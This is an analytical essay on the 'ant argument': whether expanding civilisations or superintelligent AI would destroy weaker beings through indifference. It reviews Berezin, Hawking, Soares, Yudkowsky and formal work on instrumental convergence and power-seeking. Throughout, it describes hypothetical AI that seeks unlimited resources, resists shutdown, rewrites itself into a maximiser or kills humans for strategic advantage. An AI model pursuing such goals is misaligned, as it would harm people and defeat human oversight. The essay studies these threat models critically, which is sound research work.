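# Would expanding advanced civilisations disregard the interests of weaker beings?

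## What is the ant argument, and what does it predict?

According to the ant argument, an expanding civilisation would kill beings too weak to resist it, as a side effect of projects that have nothing to do with them. A construction crew that clears a site will destroy any anthill there. The builders have nothing against ants, but they want the ground, and the ants give them no reason to build somewhere else. People who make the argument expect a civilisation able to take planets apart to act in much the same way. Some have made it about aliens and about humanity's own descendants, others about AI far more capable than people.

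An advanced civilisation here means any agent or society, biological or artificial, that can use resources on the scale of a planet, a star or more. This includes a single AI. Weaker beings have interests but cannot stop the stronger party from doing as it likes with them or their home. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, surveyed the ways a meeting with aliens could go and thought it fairly clear that humans would be the weaker side. Humans have had radio for about a century, a tiny fraction of the history of life on Earth, so any other civilisation is probably much older. One that can cross interstellar space can also do something humans cannot. The stronger side would therefore decide how contact went.

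The stronger side may be hostile, meaning that it wishes the weak harm. It may be indifferent and give their interests no weight, or it may have some concern for them, perhaps very little. The ant argument is about indifference, which is easy to confuse with hostility because both can kill the weak. But a hostile civilisation looks for victims, while an indifferent one kills only those its work happens to reach. Even careful writers have trouble sorting the cases. Baum and colleagues list accidental crushing under unintentional harm, but they put a "maximally expansive" civilisation, one that grows as fast as it sustainably can, under intentional harm. Such a civilisation would destroy humanity only if humanity got in its way, so it is clearly a case of indifference.

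Concern for weaker beings does not guarantee their safety either. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation "universalist" if it values lives, or happiness, or ecosystems equally wherever they occur. Such a civilisation could still destroy humanity if it could support more lives with the same matter and energy. Baum and colleagues include Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass, as an example of this scenario.

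The ant argument predicts how powerful civilisations would act. Whether they would be wrong to act that way is a separate question, and ethics affects the prediction only where it changes what they do. Someone can think it monstrous to flood an anthill and still expect the dam to go ahead, or think ants worthless and know that the engineers have set money aside to move them.

Warning that something might happen is also a weaker claim than predicting that it will. Elon Musk told the ant story with a road in place of a building, in a New York Times podcast quoted at length in *Elon Musk Podcast*, by the blogger Tony. Musk said that road builders roll over an anthill with no hard feelings, and that AI might do the same to people. He called this "a risk not a prediction," though others have gone further.

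### Berezin and the empty sky

The version about aliens came out of the Fermi paradox, the tension between the reasons to expect visible alien civilisations and the fact that nobody has seen one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace it to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Aliens with even a modest ability to travel or to alter their surroundings ought to have left some sign. One such sign would be a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Another would be self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find and send the copies on, so that a single launch could in principle fill a galaxy.

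Many proposed solutions to the puzzle require almost every civilisation to behave alike. For example, if the explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves before they spread, nearly all of them must do so. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, a mechanism that removed 99 per cent of civilisations would leave the puzzle almost unchanged, because the remaining 1 per cent could still spread widely.

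In 2018 the Russian physicist Alexander Berezin proposed a solution to the Fermi paradox that needs only one civilisation to behave badly. He called it "first in, last out". He defined life so broadly that a civilisation could be a society of organisms like humans, an AI that had turned on its makers, or a planet-sized mind like the one in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. It only has to grow and spread until a distant observer could detect it. He then supposed that the first life to reach interstellar travel necessarily wipes out all its competition as it expands.

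The travellers could settle a planet and kill its native life through what they build there, without anyone intending it. Good intentions at home may not prevent this, since the settling could be left to probes that take less care than the people who launched them, and a probe that copies itself needs no further permission. A single bad actor would be enough. Berezin's example was a rogue AI that fills a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself and turns every solar system into a computer. He was too quick to dismiss the question of why an AI would do this by saying that all that mattered was that it could. There are many things that agents can do but never do, and whether any powerful agent would want to do this is a large part of what is in dispute.

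Berezin argued that if the first civilisation to spread eliminates the rest, then any civilisation still around to see an empty sky is probably the first. On this view, humanity is the first to reach the edge of interstellar travel and will be the last to leave. In the anthill analogy, humans are the construction crew. Berezin considered that future worse than extinction and hoped he was wrong.

The empty sky supports him only if expanding civilisations are common. If they were common and spared the weak, many young civilisations would by now be living among stronger ones they could see. If they destroyed the weak, every young civilisation would see an empty sky, as humans do, so the silence would be evidence for destroyers over sparers. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that nobody is entitled to assume expanding civilisations are common. Once they properly accounted for the scientific uncertainties,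 they found it not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. In that case the sky is empty because nobody else is there, and its emptiness is no evidence of how the strong treat the weak.

The anthill comparison is also ambiguous about whether the expanding civilisation fails to notice weaker life or has no incentive to protect it. Berezin wrote that the civilisation "simply won't notice" the life it destroys, and compared it to a crew that demolishes an anthill to build real estate. The first version of the paper ended the comparison there, but a later version, which Big Think quotes, adds "because they lack incentive to protect it".

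Those seven words change the argument. To overlook something is ignorance, and Big Think's writer took Berezin to be talking about ignorance. A civilisation that kills by oversight might care a good deal about weaker beings, and a better survey of the site would solve the problem. A crew that lacks an incentive may know all about the anthill. A civilisation that can travel between stars can presumably tell when a planet has cities on it, so the version with the missing incentive is much the stronger of the two. (Probes are an exception. Their makers may never have built them to look.)

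### Hawking, Soares and the indifferent machine

Stephen Hawking had already used ants to make a point about AI in an October 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had complained that the press made Hawking sound like a believer in evil machines. Hawking agreed that the press often got it wrong, and said that the real risk was competence rather than malice. You are probably no ant-hater, he wrote, but if you run a hydroelectric green energy project and there is an anthill in the region you mean to flood, "too bad for the ants". In this example, the people who drown the ants have good reason to think their project is worthwhile.

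Other writers vary the example. In *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Harris (2016) describes ants that are in the way of a building. He also notes that people step over ants on the pavement and sometimes take pains not to hurt them, which suggests that human conduct towards ants is less simple than the analogy implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Its 2025 statement, *The Problem*, replaces the ants with crabgrass at a construction site. People are more indifferent to crabgrass than to ants, but the example fits less well because hardly anyone thinks that crabgrass has interests to disregard.

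A biologist put a better objection to Hawking. Living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured whatever reproduced most, and the biologist asked why an AI would compete when nobody has bred one that way. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals, but cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that it would probably still try to survive and get more resources, because both would help it achieve whatever goals it had.

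That answer depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) uses this distinction to state two theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can't infer that an agent is kind because it is intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to carve statues out of moons could both use more energy.

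Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) describes how an indifferent agent would come to kill people. Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote the post for people who expect a powerful AI to leave humans alone simply because it has no reason to bother with them. He later summarised the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

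Soares argues that an indifferent agent will take Earth's biosphere as well as the asteroids, however large the universe is, provided that the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it requires. He recalled, with a warning that he had not checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An agent might want that energy quickly because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so starting earlier would let it reach more of them.

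The biosphere would still give the agent little energy. By Soares's figure, all life on Earth contains as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in ten days. The Sun emits roughly two billion times as much light as falls on Earth, so an agent with a finished Dyson sphere would collect that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The Dyson sphere itself is the greater danger, because it would take the sunlight that Earth depends on, and any life the agent had left alone would freeze.

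People might die before the Sun goes dark. MIRI's researchers expect machinery that copies itself exponentially to give off so much waste and heat that Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of Soares's post in the comments, but he found a climate wrecked by rapid industrialisation both more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

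Soares gave one more reason a superintelligence might kill people, which is separate from the ant argument. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, so the first has a motive to get rid of them. This would be deliberate killing for strategic reasons, and it only makes sense against beings who are still somewhat dangerous. Ants pose no such threat to builders. The strategic motive may well be the more serious worry. Christiano thought that a war between AI systems, or a weak AI's struggle to take control, was more likely to kill people than pure indifference was. But evidence for that danger does not support the ant argument.

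### The argument in five steps

Put together, the versions come to this:

1. Advanced agents want ever more resources, and when they have achieved one aim they take up new ones.
2. Some of them keep expanding.
3. Their expansion uses what weaker beings live on, such as land, sunlight or a bearable climate.
4. The strong give the interests of the weak no weight.
5. Nothing else makes sparing the weak worthwhile.

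If all five steps hold, the weak lose their home and usually their lives. Berezin focused mostly on the second step, and Soares's post focused mostly on the third. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, relies heavily on the last two. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, mainly argues that there is nearly always a more efficient way for an AI to reach its goals than using humans, and that the AI will probably not care about humans even a little.

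The argument has a gap between its second and fourth steps. One bad actor is enough only if the same civilisation both expands and is indifferent to weaker beings, and no stronger, kinder neighbour is in a position to stop it.

A little algebra shows how the last steps fit together. Let *C* be what it costs the strong to spare the weak, and *B* whatever use the strong get out of having them around. Let *V* be how much survival matters to the weak, and *w* the weight that the strong give to it. Then the strong will spare the weak when

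*wV* + *B* > *C*.

Indifference means that *w* is zero, so *V* drops out, however large it is. If *B* is also zero, any cost at all is enough to doom the weak, so telling an indifferent agent that Earth is a tiny part of the universe does no good. But when *C* is very small, even a very small *w* may reverse the result. Soares says explicitly that his post covers only utter indifference, and that the claim that AI would be so indifferent needs a separate defence.

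### What the weak would lose

Most of these authors have death in mind, but the argument also predicts milder outcomes if the expansion takes less.

One possible outcome is displacement. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports Musk's suggestion that people could end up like the other primates, which humans, once much smarter, pushed into small parts of the world such as shrinking jungles, cages and zoos. This requires an expanding civilisation to take most of what weaker beings live on but leave some of it, either because the rest is not worth collecting or because somebody wants to keep a few of those beings.

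The other is the loss of a future. An expanding civilisation might leave a weaker one its planet and its sun and take everything else. Nobody would die, but the weaker civilisation could never become more than it already is. In a footnote to "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity confined to a "terrarium", when it could have filled the stars, as a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Many people would care far more about whether they and their children live. The loss of a future is much easier to predict than death, because the stronger civilisation only has to reach the other stars first and keep them, even if it doesn't want Earth and cares somewhat about the weaker one.

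Confidence in these predictions varies widely. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon, though that figure covers every route to extinction, not only the one the ant argument describes. Christiano, replying to Soares, thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities for their alien scenarios and warned against assuming that any one of them would come true.

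### What would prove it wrong

The first step is false if capable agents commonly reach a point where they have enough. Some final goals are easy to satisfy, and an agent that wanted only to keep one garden in good order might have little use for a second star. Evidence for this would be humans or artificial agents that could easily get more but consistently choose not to, even when having more would make their goals more secure. A few such agents would not be enough, because the second step requires only that some agents keep acquiring more.

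That makes the second step hard to refute by example. It fails only if something stops every expanding civilisation, or at least every one within reach of the weak. A physical limit might do this, or a tendency for fast-growing civilisations to collapse, or a neighbour that polices them. Frank Tipler argued with Carl Sagan and William Newman in the early 1980s about whether self-replicating probes would overrun the galaxy, and the question is still unsettled. In *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, Berezin (2019) proposed an upper limit on the growth of civilisations that holds however many resources they have. If he is right, the unlimited expansion he had described a year earlier cannot happen, but a limit would protect the weak only if it took hold before the expansion reached them.

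The third step fails only if advanced civilisations expand without harming weaker beings. This might happen if they prefer cold, empty places or run on something that living things do not need. Showing that they could get by without Earth would not be enough, given Soares's point about taking both Earth and the resources elsewhere. They would also have to leave alone the star that weaker beings depend on and keep their waste heat away from those beings.

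The fourth step is the most vulnerable because it requires expanding agents to give weaker beings' interests no weight, rather than just a little. In debate with Soares, Christiano has defended the idea that AI might show pseudokindness, which means spending some share of one's resources on giving existing weak agents what they want, whatever feelings, if any, lie behind it. If expanding agents are usually pseudokind, even slightly, the fourth step is false and the outcome depends on how many resources mercy would take. Showing that intelligence, or a long history of living with others, reliably produces pseudokindness would refute the step and also establish an important exception to the orthogonality thesis.

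The fifth step fails if *B* exceeds *C*, because even a completely indifferent civilisation would then have reason to keep the weak. The weak might have something to sell or be worth studying, or a third party might reward those who spare them or punish those who do not. Soares replies to the point about trade that a sufficiently capable AI would do better to take its trading partners apart and rearrange their atoms into better partners. His objection fails only if the weak can offer something that the strong could neither make nor take.

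## Would advanced agents want ever more resources?

The ant argument begins with the claim that advanced agents want ever more resources and take up new aims once they have achieved the old ones. The main support for this claim is instrumental convergence, an idea Steve Omohundro argued for before it had that name. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. His example in a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that wants only to play chess. It resists being turned off, because it could then play no more chess, and it also breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would have a reason to rob banks,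 even though nobody gave it a wish for money, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors.

Bostrom put the thesis more carefully. He wrote that some things would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes resources, survival, better thinking, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill in their tax returns without feeling a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

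Bostrom claims that resources would be useful to agents and infers that agents will pursue them. His critics mostly accept that resources would be useful but dispute the inference.

### Why resources serve almost any goal

Omohundro counts space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as the basic resources. Nearly everything an agent might want to do takes some of each. Bostrom adds that the value of resources depends on what technology can make from them, and that mature technology could make almost anything. An agent could turn spare matter into computers that run its mind faster or for longer, new lives (physical or simulated), or backups and defences. These projects could easily use up more than one planet.

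People also acquire far more than they need, but Bostrom grants that much of this is about status, mates and friends. He still thinks it is unwarranted to assume that a superintelligence with no one to impress would settle for enough computing power to run its mind and some pleasant virtual reality. This is partly because of all those other uses for resources, and partly because expansion would take so few. Once an agent can build self-replicating probes, it has to supply the resources for only one successful launch, so even marginal gains are worth having. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet, for example, could still use the matter of other stars to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and to build defences around it.

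Bostrom extends this argument to an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and gathering resources for more checks.

Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent from expanding either. An agent that heavily discounts the future puts little value today on a star it will reach in a hundred million years. But it will not need the resources for the probe that makes the last hop until about then, so it discounts them by about the same factor.

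All of these cases depend on cost, and a small piece of mathematics shows why. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and let Π₂ be a larger set that includes all of Π₁. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general result: if the old plans keep their value and the new ones come free, then

*best expected value in* Π₂ ≥ *best expected value in* Π₁.

So free resources never worsen an agent's prospects. They may not improve them either, in which case they are worth nothing to the agent, and the result no longer holds if acquiring or using them requires the agent to give something up. Bostrom accepts this and expects that agents without an easy way to expand will often not do so. He also warns that rivals of similar power complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

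### Wants that nobody has tested

Most people seem to want a decent house and some time off rather than a galaxy. If advanced agents were like them, step one would be doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, thinks this evidence is weak. He asks whether anybody has ever credibly offered an easygoing friend with no visible ambition a button that would let him change the whole world. "Nobody has actually offered him the universe," Yudkowsky writes, and we can't infer that someone lacks a preference because he hasn't acted on it if he never had the option. A person with no power over distant places may never have bothered to imagine them. Yudkowsky allows that some people really would not press the button, but he expects them to be fewer than the people who now look unambitious.

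He makes a similar point about history, that a species can be acquisitive even when most of its members are not. Many peasants were no doubt happy in their huts, without washing machines and without knowing why the stars burn. Over the centuries humanity still spread over more land, made stronger metals and learned about the stars.

This argument weakens one piece of evidence against large wants without supplying much evidence for them. The friend's modest life is little evidence either way about whether he wishes to remake the universe. People who have come into great means are a better test, and they differ. Yudkowsky himself remarks that some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, while others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. That is enough for the ant argument's second step, which needs only some agents to keep expanding, but it doesn't show that advanced agents in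 general would.

The claim about new aims is also in tension with the rest of the theory. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect advanced agents to guard their final goals against change, because an agent whose goals change will stop working for the old ones. Such an agent never adopts a new final goal, so its "new aims" can only be new means to old ends, or things it already wanted and can now get. Bostrom notes that humans, by contrast, often seem happy to let their values drift, and that someone may decide to have a child while expecting to value the child later in a way they do not yet. A civilisation of such beings could acquire new final goals indefinitely, but those goals would not necessarily require more resources.

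### An agent that has enough

The idea of a want that stays hidden until the means arrive can be made exact. Take an agent whose utility, the number that measures how well things are going by its own lights, depends on how many stars it controls:

*U*(*R*) = 1 − e^(−*R*).

The first star brings the agent 63 per cent of the way to perfect satisfaction, and the fifth takes it past 99 per cent. When it has *R* stars, the marginal gain in satisfaction is e^(−*R*) per star. If the effort of acquiring each extra star lowers its satisfaction by *c*, the agent stops when e^(−*R*) falls to *c*. With *c* at one millionth, that happens at about 14 stars. If better technology makes *c* a million times smaller, it stops at about 28.

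Now give the agent one more want, worth a billionth of a unit for every star and never levelling off:

*U*(*R*) = 1 − e^(−*R*) + 0.000000001 × *R*.

If acquiring a star takes a millionth, the new term makes no practical difference and the agent still stops at about 14 stars. If it takes only a trillionth, every further star is worth about a thousand times what it takes to acquire it, however many the agent already has, so the agent never stops.

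In an intermediate case, utility grows as the logarithm of *R*. Utility then has no ceiling, but each star adds less than the one before, so the agent stops at 1/*c* stars.

| Cost of one more star | Utility levels off | Utility grows as a logarithm | Levels off, plus a billionth per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | about 14 stars | a million stars | about 14 stars |
| One trillionth | about 28 stars | a trillion stars | no limit |

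The logarithmic agent is satiable, but a trillion stars is more than the Milky Way holds, so it could still want its neighbours' resources.

At 14 stars, the extra term supplies about one part in seventy million of the agent's utility. An observer at that stage could not tell the agent from one that was truly content, and the agent itself might not have noticed that it wanted more. Modest behaviour by an agent with few resources is therefore weak evidence that it would stay modest with more. Yudkowsky expects an AI's wants to be messy, with perhaps a hundred pieces. If the AI could always satisfy even one of them slightly better by spending "one more erg of energy", he argues, it would have a reason to enclose the Sun. He also thinks training is more likely to produce such wants than limited ones, because a utility function that covers the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery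 to limit it in space, time and effort.

The example assumes that the extra term never levels off and always outweighs whatever the agent dislikes about getting another star. Physical limits may prevent that. The agent's dislikes also include any distress it feels about whoever lives there, so a civilisation with some concern for weaker beings may have much more reason to avoid inhabited stars than empty ones.

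The argument also requires that no other preference cancel the greedy term. A faint preference for leaving the universe as the agent found it, worth two billionths per star, would outweigh that term and stop expansion. An agent with a hundred odd wants might have some like this too, but they are probably rarer than greedy ones. Most wants about faraway places require expansion, even the negative ones: an agent that hates cosmic dust would have to go everywhere to remove it. Only a want about limiting its own impact would hold the agent back. This favours Yudkowsky, but how much depends on where an agent's wants come from, which the arithmetic doesn't determine.

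The satiable agent is also less safe than it looks in the table, which is based on the agent acquiring stars one at a time. With self-replicating probes, a single launch would be enough to acquire them all. An agent with 14 stars can still gain a little under a millionth of a unit from the rest of the universe. If launching the probes means giving up less than that, it will launch them, and they won't stop at 28 stars.

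### The lazy agent's successor

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above some threshold and does not look for the best one. The agent with the levelling-off utility is not a satisficer, since it takes every gain that is worth the resources required, while a satisficer forgoes such gains once it has reached its threshold. A satisficer seems the obvious kind of AI or alien neighbour to hope for.

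Yudkowsky argues that a satisficer's contentment is unstable. A satisficer wants a good enough result, and it could get one by building a maximiser, an agent that seeks the best result. He compares it to a very lazy person who could make "non-lazy genies" to serve them, which might be the laziest thing to do. An AI might likewise rewrite its own code to become a maximiser.

This shows only that a satisficer may build a maximiser. Many other plans also clear the threshold, and the agent's choice among them depends on how it searches. An agent that picks the plan with the least effort could well choose the genie, while one that picks the most familiar plan might never consider it. Yudkowsky's conclusion becomes more likely over time, however, because a maximiser has no reason to turn itself back into a satisficer. Suppose that each time a satisficer makes a large decision, there is one chance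 in a thousand that it hands over to a maximiser. The chance that it has done so is 63 per cent after a thousand such decisions and over 99 per cent after five thousand. To remain a satisficer for good, the agent would need the chance to be zero or to keep shrinking. It could achieve this by rejecting any plan that creates an unlimited successor. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that training is unlikely to produce this rule either.

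What the successor maximises also matters. If a satisficer builds a maximiser whose utility levels off, that successor is the agent in the first column of the table. It expands without end only if expansion has almost no downside or if its goals unintentionally include a desire with no upper limit.

Yudkowsky regards all this as the technical version of a simpler argument about which AIs get built. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another, because easygoing minds are not the most profitable. This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies would stop at contented machines. It doesn't directly apply to aliens or humanity's descendants, since nobody is building them for profit, though competition might also select against the easygoing among them.

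### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would help them achieve their goals. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what it would take, the chance of success and the alternatives. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, and acquiring them would only delay the milk.

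A natural reply is that the downsides of expanding shrink as agents grow more capable, as Bostrom says of self-replicating probes. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence would see little downside to expanding has made an assumption about its desires, of the kind the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π, for example, may hate to stop for even a moment. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't make the downside small. But an agent that can do many things at once need not stop calculating to expand, and for most goals a single probe would take a tiny share of a star-sized civilisation's resources. Expanding has a large downside only for agents that mind expansion itself. There may be many of them, but the argument for step one still works if there are also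 many others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength. He is writing about AI and the disempowerment of humanity, but the division works for any powerful agent:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
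- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks writers on AI risk tend to argue for Goal Realization and then assume the rest of their case. He says he has plenty of use for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have more than one goal and will not always sacrifice the others to the one that requires money. He adds that most people want to be paid, few would do serious harm for a fortune, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because the prospect is "rather unappealing". *Utility Engineering* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI language models. They moderately favoured power that did not require force, and the larger models strongly disfavoured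 power that did.

The bank robbery example is a good objection to the ant argument as a whole, but it doesn't refute step one. Thorstad wants the money, but he leaves it in the bank because he gives weight to the people he would hurt. Whether an expanding civilisation would do the same is the question in step four. He would have no such reason to leave money on an uninhabited asteroid. His remark about world domination is relevant to step one, since it suggests that people's desire for power has a limit. Thorstad infers from people's conduct that most of them do not want the world, while Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that nobody has offered it to them. Very few people have ever been in a position to take it, and most of those had spent their lives trying to reach that position, so they may not be typical.

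### A theorem about keeping options open

Informal arguments like Omohundro's persuaded only some people, so several researchers have attempted formal proofs. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It uses Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

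In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or enter a state it can never leave, which represents being shut down. The right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. The researchers define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. The power on the right is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers. The power on the left is between 1/2 and 2/3.

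The theorem generalises this. Suppose that action A opens up a set of futures that the agent can reach in no other way, and that this set includes a copy of the futures open after action B, with only the names of the states changed. Then, for any reward function, across all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states, A beats B at least as often as B beats A. In this sense, the action that keeps more options open is better under "most" reward functions, and so is staying alive, since a dead agent has no options.

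Turner and colleagues have proved that optimal agents tend to seek power, but not how strongly. If an agent can choose among *n* states and stay in whichever it likes best, and rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one option to two raises this from 0.5 to 0.67. Going from a hundred to two hundred raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995, so a small penalty would be enough to deter the agent. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and the researchers leave extending it to systems that have learned their behaviour to later work. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

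One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about whether an agent would let people switch it off. That matters once the agent is already doing something terrible, but it doesn't show whether the agent would set out to do so. The ant argument has the same gap, because an agent can want to survive without wanting ever more resources.

He also asks what happens if the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can wander for ever but which it can never leave. The agent might count sheep there, he suggests. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this is right, and dangerous agents can be lured into a harmless activity, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat them as one.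 But if an agent can group states like that, counting them is not a good guide to what it would do. The objection undermines the counting argument, but it offers less reassurance that a civilisation would be content in a Dreamland. A real Dreamland would run on physical machines, and its inhabitants could want more of them, and strong defences around them, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

Thorstad's last objection is the most fundamental. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if they were shuffled has no influence on it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that would make him act wickedly, but hardly changes his chance of being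 wicked. His values come from his genes and upbringing, and the theorem does not model where values come from.

That seems right, but the process that forms an agent's values could make it less acquisitive than random values would, or much more so. Thorstad expects an intelligent agent with decent training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down, though he may be too quick to assume that an agent that knows this will also care. Natural selection, by contrast, has often favoured wanting more territory.

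### What random desires would favour

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. He represents them as a function that assigns each possible world a number, drawn at random so that no world has an advantage and no number carries information about another. He then asks what a rational agent with those desires would do.

He proves that in a single choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. With more options or later choices, three biases appear. The agent leans towards acts with more predictable results (here he assumes that the random numbers follow a bell curve). In many decisions, it leans towards keeping its present desires. It also leans towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose somebody offers the agent ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one.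 If it cares only about which prize it ends up with, it will probably wait on the first day, because it takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, and the chance of that is one in ten.

These leanings make some choices more likely, but they don't let us predict what an agent will do. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, though neither answer is likely. He also shows that with *n* acts available, the agent has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of picking each one, so with three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance. A leaning towards further choices can also favour risk. For example, it favours playing Russian roulette, with another choice each time the agent survives, over a safe option that ends the game.

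Gallow found no bias towards survival as such, better technology or more resources, and he concludes that Bostrom's thesis is "mostly false". His models don't justify so strong a conclusion about resources. Resources are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, and his one-off decisions leave no later choices to make. In sequential decisions he does find the bias towards having more choices, which one would expect resources to provide, though he says that whether they do depends on the details of the case. His result should lower confidence that a random agent is bound to want ever more resources, but it is not evidence that random agents would be satisfied with few.

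### Power, near-absolute power and stars

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, set out to rescue what is true in the thesis. His agents face decision trees, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance, and each strategy gives them a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. He calls an agent random if it maximises expected utility and we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. A goal is then

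- *weakly* convergent if, between two options, a random agent is at least as likely to take the one that serves the goal better;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to;
- *absolutely* convergent if it is practically certain to.

Tarsney understands power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, and he proves two results. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, preferring it is strictly convergent. If it extends the range in every direction, preferring it is absolutely convergent. The second result holds because an agent in the stronger position can start from the best lottery available in the weaker one, shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and do slightly better. This works for any agent that prefers some outcome to another, and such an agent will accept a small enough sacrifice or risk to reach the stronger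 position. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, though Tarsney admits that treating any resource as useful for every purpose is an idealisation.

Real choices seldom look like this, since most of them add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict which of any two a random agent is likelier to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the shield position, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the lever position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, and the others get 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster takes the shield, which cuts the chance of disaster to zero instead of 1/12. An agent that cares for only one outcome takes the lever, which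 gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Ranking either position as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of these agents' choices.

Protection matters for step one, because an agent whose wants have levelled off is one of Tarsney's easily pleased agents. It already has nearly everything it wants, so it would seek more resources only to protect itself. The number of stars it needs for that depends on the threats it faces. It might stop early if it has nothing to fear, but want a great many if it has an unpredictable neighbour.

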